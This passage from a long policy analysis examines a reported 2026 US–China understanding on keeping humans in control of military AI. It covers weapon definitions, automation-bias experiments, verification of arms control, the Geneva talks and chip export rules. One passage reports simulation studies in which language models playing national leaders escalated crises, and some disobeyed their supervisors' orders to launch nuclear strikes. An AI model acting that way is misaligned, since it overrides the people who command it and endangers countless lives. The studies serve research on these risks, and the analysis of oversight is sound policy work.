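2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
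4. It kills indiscriminately, regardless of circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most analysts take this to mean that a weapon must have all five. Hardly any army would want one, since a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks everyone would threaten its owners too. China can therefore reject unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

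The description of acceptable weapons is more informative. They may be highly autonomous if they always remain under human control, and one sign of that control is that people can suspend them at any time. Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen. If he meant them in the usual Chinese sense, he was endorsing something like the stop rule, which would still allow his army to buy weapons that select their own targets.

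The two policies treat the four cases as follows.

| Case | US directive, January 2023 text | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on automatic | Permissible, with no senior review | Acceptable if a person can stop it |
| Drone that loses its link | Permissible only if senior officials have approved it to select its own targets | Probably not "unacceptable", because it lacks some of the five characteristics |
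| Cyber operation by an AI agent | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities | Probably outside the definition unless it can kill |
| Officer approving 80 targets | Permissible if he exercises "appropriate" judgement | Acceptable, because a person is in control |

The ship's gun does not need senior review because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against fast or massed attacks. The exemption covers only weapons aimed at objects, such as missiles, not people.

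### Whether the understanding asks for more

The start rule would not require either country to change anything. The stop rule would add little to either country's written policy, because the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI already call for the ability to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, and China's definition of an acceptable weapon includes a similar condition. The stop rule could still make a practical difference for drones that keep operating after losing contact, if the two governments applied it strictly.

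Only the approval rule would go well beyond both countries' stated policies, which now leave room for weapons that choose their own targets. It might not disrupt current American operations much. Just Security concludes that the US military does not appear to authorise fully autonomous weapons for offensive use at present, although the Pentagon has never said so directly. The rule would conflict with future operations. Bondar and Mande report a 2027 budget request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with $225 million.

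They also explain why armies want to reduce human involvement. In Ukraine, a single strike by a small piloted drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Nobody can run many thousands of drones that way. Those people are involved now because the technology needs them, and a rule requiring human involvement would have to keep someone there even when it no longer does.

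In February the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, an American AI company that wanted assurances that its model would not be used in fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept restrictions. The dispute makes it harder to believe that the administration had already settled on a strict approval rule, though officials could reasonably object to a supplier setting military policy and still accept the same limit from their own president.

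Bessent's broadest phrase, "any military decisions," does go beyond existing American policy in one respect. It would include cyber operations, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, and software that recommends targets or plans attacks, which may not count as a weapon. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat such software as an autonomous weapon when it can select and attack targets without an operator. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the program that commands it. If Bessent's wording were official policy, it would already cover that program. Nothing else he said suggests that he intended such a large change to American policy.

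### How often people overrule a machine

Both the approval rule and the stop rule depend on people being willing to disagree with a computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer with a strong automation bias approves that advice while exercising very little judgement.

Horowitz, the official who handled the 2023 directive, is also a political scientist who has studied this problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), he and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first made their own identification. Some then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

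Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could leave an officer worse at checking the machine than no course at all, and only deeper training would help.

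A second set of experiments more closely resembled the decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed more than 500 people images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images without its marking, had to say which it was, and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

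The participants had made up their own minds before the robot spoke, which is supposed to be a safeguard. An officer who sees the machine's answer first, as in the case of the 80 targets, has even less protection. If a tenth of the software's proposals were wrong, which is the error rate Abraham's sources gave for the Israeli system, eight of those targets would be bad. An officer who initially doubted all eight but gave way as often as the participants did would still approve about five. That estimate is probably low, because an officer with 20 seconds per target is unlikely to spot all eight.

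The calculation is only an illustration. Both experiments used members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, and the images in the second were deliberately hard to remember. Military operators have training and rules of engagement, and may have lawyers to consult. They can also be tired, frightened and short of time.

Real incidents suggest that training and organisation matter a great deal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and its crew fired. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) found that the Army had encouraged more reliance on automation with Patriot, while the Navy kept the operators of Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, more actively involved.

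Human judgement can fail even when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More deference to the machine might have saved the passengers. So the case for human involvement can't rest on people making fewer mistakes. A better argument is that people and machines make different mistakes, so a second check helps if it is independent.

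The officer in CNN's report who rechecked the intelligence on the merchant ship did that kind of check. Every version of Bessent's rule would count this officer and the one who approves a target every 20 seconds as equally "involved". A useful rule would have to cover the time available for each decision, access to evidence other than the machine's recommendation, and real freedom to refuse.

### Starting with a vague principle

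The best defence of the understanding is that governments usually agree on a principle before its details. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes a similar argument about the earlier promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce that promise. Each had its own reasons for the policy and would have followed it anyway. On this view, a principle can be useful without detailed terms because neither country is asking the other for a concession. Brookings suggests the promise as a possible model for later understandings on AI.

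Vague language is also normal in this field, and it would be unfair to expect Trump and Xi to resolve in an hour what diplomats have debated for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that there is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the phrases governments use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

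That defence works well against the charge that the understanding is worthless because it is vague, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect progress. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a vague phrase, but Directive 3000.09 ties it to tests, training and sign-off by officials. The Shenzhen understanding has no known equivalent requirements. US–China talks on military AI have also gone badly before. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mostly diplomats.

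The Brookings model also fits nuclear weapons better than conventional ones. Both governments could describe human control of a nuclear launch in much the same way, and neither planned to give it up. With conventional weapons, Beijing can say a drone is under human control because someone can switch it off, while the Pentagon calls the same drone autonomous. Under these different definitions, each government could keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

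As a second step, officials from both countries could go through a handful of cases, like the ship's gun and the drone that loses its link, and say which ones they think the two presidents ruled out. This would not need a treaty. The two sides might well disagree about the drone, but it would be better to discover that before an attack.

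## Whether either side could check the other

If officials from both countries went through the cases and agreed that a drone must not pick its own target after losing its radio link, each government would want to know whether the other was obeying the rule. Udinmwen's complaint applies here too, because Bessent mentioned no inspections, reporting or penalty for a breach in the remarks that Reuters quoted.

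The lack of a penalty matters less than it seems, because no court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about weapons. The realistic sanction is that the other side stops keeping it too. But a government can only retaliate against a breach it has noticed, so enforcement depends on verification, the means of checking whether the other side is keeping its promise.

### What an inspector can count

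Nuclear treaties mostly limit physical objects. A missile is large, lasts for decades and needs a silo, a submarine or a launch vehicle, and satellites can photograph many of these. Inspectors carried out hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments have declared 97 production facilities under the treaty banning chemical weapons, and these are also open to inspection.

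Inspectors could use measurements to tell apart weapons that looked alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which was identical from the outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both governments could trust the reading because it was a physical measurement.

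Human approval of a strike may take one second in a command post that the other side cannot see. A ship's gun looks the same whether its captain has set it to manual or automatic. An army that requires approval for every drone strike could drop the requirement in a software update, and neither its drones nor the craters they leave would look any different.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even inspectors who understood a model completely might not know whether a person has to approve a strike, because that often depends on the commander's orders and the software around the model.

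Governments have sometimes regulated conduct without inspectors. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other's ships, and they met every year to review complaints. That worked fairly well because captains could tell when their ships had nearly been rammed, whereas the victims of a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved it.

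### Possible checks and the secrets they would expose

Better checks on compliance usually reveal more of a state's secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare when arms races cost so much. They argued that a state will not trust an agreement if it sees too little of the other side's forces, but may prefer an arms race to letting a rival see too much of its own. An ideal check would reveal only whether a state is complying.

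None of the obvious checks on military AI comes close to that ideal.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of weapons and command posts | Whether a system required approval on the day of the visit | Software, sensors and clues to how an enemy could jam or deceive them |
| Shared logs of strikes | Who approved each strike, and how quickly | Targets, intelligence sources and the pace of operations |
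| Exchange of doctrine | What officers are supposed to do | The circumstances in which an army would hold its fire |
| Notification of accidents and tests | Whatever the other side decides to report | That a programme exists, or that a system failed |
| Hotline | The other side's explanation of an incident | Almost nothing |

Shared logs look the most promising, because cryptography could protect much of their content. When an officer approves a strike, the army could compute a short digital fingerprint of the record and send only that to the other government. If the two governments later disputed a strike, the army would reveal that record, and the other side could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. This would prevent anyone from inventing an approval afterwards. But software could enter an officer's name without the officer having looked at anything, and an army could leave a strike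 out of the log.

Auditors could check a random sample of strike records instead of opening every one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a formula for finding tampered computer chips by random sampling that works equally well for strikes. If auditors open a fraction *p* of the records and *n* of the strikes had no proper approval, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they opened 1% of the records, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one violation if there were 100, but less than a 10% chance if there were ten. A small audit could therefore expose a routine practice but would probably miss an occasional breach. It also assumes that the log is complete and that auditors can recognize an improper approval from the record.

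Exchanging doctrine would be easier. The main American rules are already public, while China is not known to have published an equivalent to Directive 3000.09, so Beijing would be giving up more. Brookings recommends something similar for AI in general, a regular exchange of methods between technical experts without concessions from either side. In July, it considered "red lines" on matters such as autonomous military escalation too ambitious for the next phase of US–China talks. Four months later, Bessent announced what sounds very much like a red line.

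The two governments have made some progress on notification. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described the result of Xi's September visit to Washington as an agreement to discuss a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, a more cautious description than accounts that reported a new channel. Such a mechanism could stop an accident from turning into a war. If a Chinese drone strayed and hit an American ship, Beijing could at least say quickly that nobody had ordered it. But the Americans would have to take China's word for it, and Beijing could conveniently give the same explanation for a deliberate attack.

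A hotline works only if the other side answers it. Isaac Kardon, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) after an earlier US–China summit, called it "a heroic assumption, given past practice" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis.

### What verification research covers

Most technical research on verifying AI agreements covers the development of powerful civilian models in data centres, not weapons. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments could locate AI chips, show that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirm that the model being tested is the one its owner uses. Inspectors could start counting chips at once, but most other methods would need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also addresses large-scale development and deployment,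 and combines more than 20 mechanisms into six layers.

These methods rely on features of data centres that drones lack. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that intelligence agencies can find, and a limit on training can be expressed as a number. A drone can carry its computer on a small board, and an army may own a hundred thousand drones. The methods might work better for military software that may well run in a data centre, such as a program that proposes targets or an AI agent that attacks computer networks. But military data centres are among the last places either government would open to the other.

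Aarne and Petrie, who do consider weapons, propose attaching a secure processor to an AI chip to prove what the chip has been running without revealing everything about it. In principle, such a processor could confirm that a drone's software still contained an approval step. They acknowledge serious difficulties with military systems: a state could stop the checks at any moment or swap the chips in wartime, and the checks might reveal other facts about the weapon. The check would be most likely to fail during a war, when a rule on military decisions matters most.

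Two of Scher and Thiergart's ideas would transfer more easily. One is to interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Soldiers know whether their unit waits for approval, even when satellite images don't show it, though a Chinese officer who reported this to Americans would take an enormous risk. The other is to build AI systems that refuse to break international agreements. For example, a targeting program might not release a weapon until a person had approved it. Scher and Thiergart thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, and possibly very hard for more capable ones. The other side would still have to confirm that the program in the field was the one it had examined.

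Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for formal arms control on AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. These include hotlines, notification and exchanges of doctrine. They are worth having, but they would not let Washington or Beijing check whether an officer on the other side had approved a strike.

### Whether an uncheckable promise is worthless

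The record of unverified promises is mixed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without agreeing on inspections. Both countries still made deep cuts, though American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Both leaders had their own reasons to want those weapons out of the hands of scattered units during the Soviet collapse.

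The best defence of the Shenzhen understanding is that each government has its own reasons to keep humans in control, as Brookings argued about the nuclear promise of 2024. A president who let software start a war would give away the most important power of the office, and the Chinese Communist Party is at least as protective of its command over the army. Experiments give both governments further reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Today's models are much more capable, but the later study found that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

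This argument works well for the start rule. Neither government gains by letting software begin a war, so neither needs to inspect the other. The argument is much less convincing for the approval rule, because waiting for a person to approve each strike slows an army down in battle. In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes Bessent as saying "there's nothing to do with competition" in the understanding, but that can't be true of the approval rule if it slows an army down.

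A hypothetical example shows how the advantage of acting faster affects such a promise. Suppose each army scores 3 if both wait for approval and 1 if neither does. If only one waits, it scores 0 and the faster army scores 2. If the other side waits with probability *p*, an army scores 3*p* on average by waiting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, by not waiting. Waiting is therefore better if *p* is above one half.

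If speed decides battles, an army that waits alone scores −3. Waiting is then worth 6*p* − 3, and *p* has to exceed four fifths. Each side needs much more confidence in the other before it will keep its promise. Verification would help, even if imperfect, as long as it raised confidence above that threshold. But if being the only fast army were worth more than mutual restraint, say 4 points, even certainty that the other side was waiting would not be enough without a penalty for breaking the promise.

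Nobody knows which set of numbers is right, and the answer surely varies by weapon. Navies have already decided not to wait when a gun is defending a ship against missiles. An extra five minutes matters little for an air strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow.

Armies can also recover some of the time by adding staff. The website Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, relays investigative reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer handling them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Giving each decision five minutes of an officer's attention would take about 84 officers working at once. That is expensive but feasible for a superpower, so a high rate of fire does not by itself rule out careful approval, though it does make shortcuts very tempting.

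### What the two armed forces are building

Since neither side can inspect the other, outsiders have to judge the promise partly by conduct. On 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, two Pentagon officials issued a one-page memo on a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

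The mission statement that Vincent quotes refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "persistent combat power" but not to human approval. This omission is not evidence of a breach, because "unmanned" only means that nobody is on board, and the rules on approval belong in Directive 3000.09. The memo also includes plans for robotics career fields, so people will certainly be involved in some capacity. Still, the command exists to field drones in very large numbers, and each additional drone makes individual approval harder.

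The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Yet its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said at the time that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Bessent said something similar nine months later. The Pentagon was apparently willing to state this principle but not to let a supplier enforce it.

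In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), the appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If the American government considers a domestic supplier's influence over its own software a security risk, it is very unlikely to allow Chinese inspectors anything similar.

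Evidence about Chinese forces comes mostly from tenders, patents and state media, which show what the army wants more reliably than what it has. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of such documents and research papers. About two dozen tenders and patents described drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also unveiled a self-driving combat-support vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. One person can start or stop a swarm that large but could not examine 200 targets in a fast attack.

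That is consistent with China's stated position, which accepts highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend them. Both armed forces are therefore preparing for wars in which a person supervises many machines. Their conduct fits a promise that a human will start an operation and be able to stop it, but is hard to reconcile with a promise that a human will approve each strike.

### The decision in Geneva

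While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over international rules for autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Early on 21 November, about ten hours after the first reports of Bessent's interview, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty.

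Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most countries had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on the last night, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold, who edits a newsletter for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Washington as well as Moscow for weakening the text. Bot Mutiny reports that diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused the Russians of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a consensus.

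The United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. This second American account of the Shenzhen talks supports what Bessent said about their subject. But "discussed" is weaker than "agreed", and American diplomats had good reason to use the stronger word because governments at the conference were demanding action. Bot Mutiny got the wording from the Guardian, so the choice of verb is weak evidence.

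China has expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, so its formal position is more supportive than that of the United States. This commits Beijing to little, because its own definition would ban few weapons. Breaking Defense reported that China abstained in 2023 when the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, partly because it disagreed with the definitions.

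Even a binding protocol might not have let either side check the other, since the convention has no inspection system of its own. The drafters in Geneva could help more by defining human control in terms that both Washington and Beijing accept. The two governments could then at least agree on what counts as a violation, which they would have to do before designing any check.

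## Whether the summit produced results

Bessent ranked the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, although nobody had defined it or arranged a way to check it. Most commentators thought the trip had achieved little, but few were replying to Bessent. Several published before his interview, and several were judging the three-way meeting with Putin, which produced nothing on AI.

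### Which meeting the critics had in mind

The harshest verdicts concern the three-way meeting, which ended with the Declaration toward Peace. Campbell (2026) called it "platitude-rich" the same day in TIME's *Xi, Trump, and Putin Summit Makes History but Not Much Else*. Analysts in AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) found it "light on substance but immensely symbolic". AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) reported that others thought it had exposed the limits of Trump's faith in personal relationships. Two weeks later, Carle (2026) gave an essay the even blunter title *Nothing Good Came from the Shenzhen Tripartite Summit*.

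In *What America Got in Shenzhen*, Barber (2026) complained that the three leaders had reached no agreement on the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Barber also quoted the broadcaster Katty Kay, who didn't think much had come out of the meeting "apart from the photo ops". But Trump called the meeting "bigger than Yalta", the 1945 conference that helped shape postwar Europe, and rated it 12 out of 10.

A reader could accept all of this criticism and still welcome a promise that Trump and Xi made to each other without Putin.

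Other verdicts covered the whole trip or US–China relations. An NPR report carried by member stations such as KPBS found that Trump offered few actual results. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cited analysts who thought that chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington would soon test the goodwill. The most detailed assessment was *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis carried by AsiaOne. Its reporters concluded that Trump had "few concrete gains to show", at least in public announcements.

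| Published by | Online (GMT) | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 19 Nov, 11:31 | Three-way meeting |
| CNA | 20 Nov, 05:32 | US–China relations |
| AFP | 20 Nov, 06:13 | Three-way meeting |
| AsiaOne | 20 Nov, 08:25 | Three-way meeting |
| *First reports of Bessent's interview* | *20 Nov, 17:36* | *Military AI* |
| AsiaOne | 21 Nov, 08:58 | Trump's three meetings with Xi in 2026 |
| Barber | 23 Nov | Three-way meeting |
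| Carle | 3 Dec | Three-way meeting |

The Reuters analysis went online about 15 hours after the first reports of the interview, but it doesn't mention the understanding. It lists AI among the subjects that Trump said he had discussed with Xi. The reporters may have spoken to their analysts before Bessent went on television, or they may have thought one American's account wasn't enough to count the understanding as a gain. None of the analysts they quoted rejected the understanding.

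Those analysts mostly asked which side had won. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of Chinese and Asia-Pacific studies at a Taiwanese university, said Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" and that he had achieved it through the meetings. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Beijing had gained room for manoeuvre on Taiwan and technology, while "strategically, the US has indeed gained nothing".

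Wang was counting advantages over a rival, although the remark sounds as if it covers everything, including AI. A rule that binds both armies equally gives neither an advantage, so Wang's count would not include it even if it one day prevented a war.

### What counts as a result

None of these writers defines a "concrete gain" or an "actual result", but their examples suggest they were looking for a signed text, a completed purchase, a freed prisoner or a changed rule. People who weren't in the room can confirm all of these. Trump's score of 12 out of 10 was display, as was Xi's decision to greet him at the airport, which Trump called "a big win" before the talks had begun.

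The test should also require that the change would probably not have happened without the meeting. Otherwise a summit gets credit for anything the two governments did that week.

The only joint commitment in the Chinese readout was an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Like other promises to keep talking, it falls somewhere between a result and a display. Beijing had already unveiled the "strategic stability" framework in May, and its foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

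Here is how the main items on the agenda do on this test.

| Item | Position after Shenzhen | Tangible result? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Still due to expire on 10 January | No |
| Farm purchases | China is on track with soybeans but has delivered only a fraction of its other pledges | No |
| Rare earths | Chinese shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 | No |
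| Chips | Tighter US restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting | No, because the US had issued them beforehand |
| Detained Americans | China has freed neither of the two whose release Washington wants | No |
| Military AI | One American official has described an unwritten understanding | Not yet |

The summit's results were poor, but nobody had promised better ones on trade. In the truce that Trump and Xi struck in South Korea in 2025, both governments suspended some of their tariffs and export restrictions on each other. They extended the truce for only a short period during Xi's visit to Washington in September, as CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) noted at the time. A further extension will probably have to wait until the two presidents meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

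The governments have also proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, through the Board of Trade. Before the summit, a senior American official said there would be no progress to announce on those cuts either (Scott, 2026, *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit*). The Board had met for the first time only six days earlier, by video. After the summit, Bessent described the presidents' trade discussion as "robust", but Reuters found no specifics in his remarks. The White House, by contrast, credited the whole trip with "Billions in Economic Growth" in the title of its fact sheet.

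Farm trade was the area most likely to produce a quick result. Trump said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers, and a new Chinese purchase would have helped him politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy "to show more results".

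Chen spoke on the day of the meeting, before Bessent's interview, and apparently had commercial rivalry over AI in mind rather than safety. On safety, Scott reported that both governments had been exploring whether the dangers of powerful AI might offer common ground. Three people briefed on the preparations said that AI safeguards were on the agenda, and the Washington Post had described proposals for joint testing of advanced models and for a direct channel to report incidents.

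Either proposal would count as a tangible result once it was working, because somebody would have to run the tests or answer the messages. Bessent mentioned neither in the remarks that Reuters quoted. He announced a rule on military decisions, which was not among the leaked proposals. Officials may have prepared that rule more discreetly because military subjects are sensitive. The subject may also have come up in conversation without any preparation, which would explain why Bessent's three descriptions of the rule differ.

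For now the understanding on military AI fails the test. There is no joint text, and neither president is known to have changed an order or a regulation because of it. But the test is less fair to this item than to any other, because purchases and prisoner releases are easy to see, whereas a promise of restraint succeeds when something doesn't happen. If a Chinese or American commander refuses in 2028 to let software begin an attack, people outside the command post are unlikely to learn of it or to connect it to an hour's conversation in Shenzhen.

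Early verdicts on summits can also be wrong. Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik in October 1986 without an agreement, and many people called the meeting a failure. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that built on those talks. But in 1986 both countries already had teams negotiating that treaty, with detailed positions on paper. The closest equivalent for military AI is the US–China dialogue on AI, which the September summit launched, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Neither government is known to have asked its delegation to work on a rule for military decisions.

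Bessent ranked the unwritten AI understanding among the trip's major achievements, but it could be one without being large if the trip produced no new truce, tariff deal or prisoner release. Still, Bessent is a Treasury Secretary who had just been in trade talks, and he could have given more time to trade. He may have thought that the AI understanding mattered more.

### The chip rule and the Nvidia scandal

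The clearest policy change on 19 November went against China. The United States closed a gap in its limits on AI chip sales to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that these companies had been able to rent time in other countries on leading chips they could not legally buy. Bessent said the most advanced chip they could buy, with a licence, was still the H200, a second-tier product from Nvidia, which dominates the market.

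The Commerce Department made its new rule public on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, even if the customer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent.

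"Significant" has a numerical definition here, unlike "major" in Bessent's remarks. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published figures, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. An operator below it could run a modest business but not train a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because the rule combines the processing performance of data centres that work as a single network.

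Data centres already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Commerce Department also extended its licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt.

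The timing owed much to a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an ally of Trump, resigned in November after it was revealed that he had an affair with a woman who US intelligence believes is a Chinese spy. According to the Reuters analysis on AsiaOne, the administration has since tried to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies get around the chip restrictions. A week before the summit, CNA's *How Nvidia scandal, US midterm losses could affect Trump’s hand with Xi* (2026) reported doubts about how much leverage Trump would have.

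Bessent told CNBC that the spying allegations had not come up between the two presidents. He also played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, saying officials were all following Trump's instructions.

The new rule fits poorly with Wang's claim that China's gains included "the easing of the technology embargo". Wang may have meant the H200 licences, which let Chinese companies buy a better chip than Washington once allowed. That gain now looks smaller, since Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably "many years behind".

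### Whether competition can leave the understanding alone

Bessent insisted that the contest over AI would not affect the understanding. The new chip rule is a good test of that claim because the contest is partly military. According to Morrison Foerster's lawyers, Washington has been tightening its controls since 2022 to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI for both military and civilian purposes. So the Trump administration is trying to hold back Chinese military AI while, by Bessent's account, agreeing with Xi on how to use military AI.

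It is not hypocritical for rivals to agree on rules while they continue to compete, because they are the governments that most need rules to prevent an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. Washington and Beijing were raising tariffs on each other to extraordinary levels a few months later, but neither withdrew the promise.

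Talks are more fragile than promises. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Those disputes were about Taiwan rather than chips, but they show that China is willing to stop discussing military safety over unrelated disagreements. It has vowed to retaliate against the latest American technology curbs, though it could do so without suspending talks.

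Bessent may well be right that a principle can survive competition, because each government can keep a person in charge of its own forces without meeting the other. But officials would have to meet, probably many times, to decide what "major" means or whether a drone may choose its own target, and a dispute over chips could easily interrupt those talks.

Competition also affects how much each side would give up under the rule. If people must approve every strike, the army with the better AI loses more speed. An administration that believes it has a long lead should therefore expect a strict rule to hurt the United States more than China, which would give Xi a good reason to accept it and American commanders a good reason to object. But China can build drones in enormous numbers, and a large fleet would need many people to approve its strikes. A rule that only requires a person to start the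 operation would have little effect on either side.

### The case for a holding pattern

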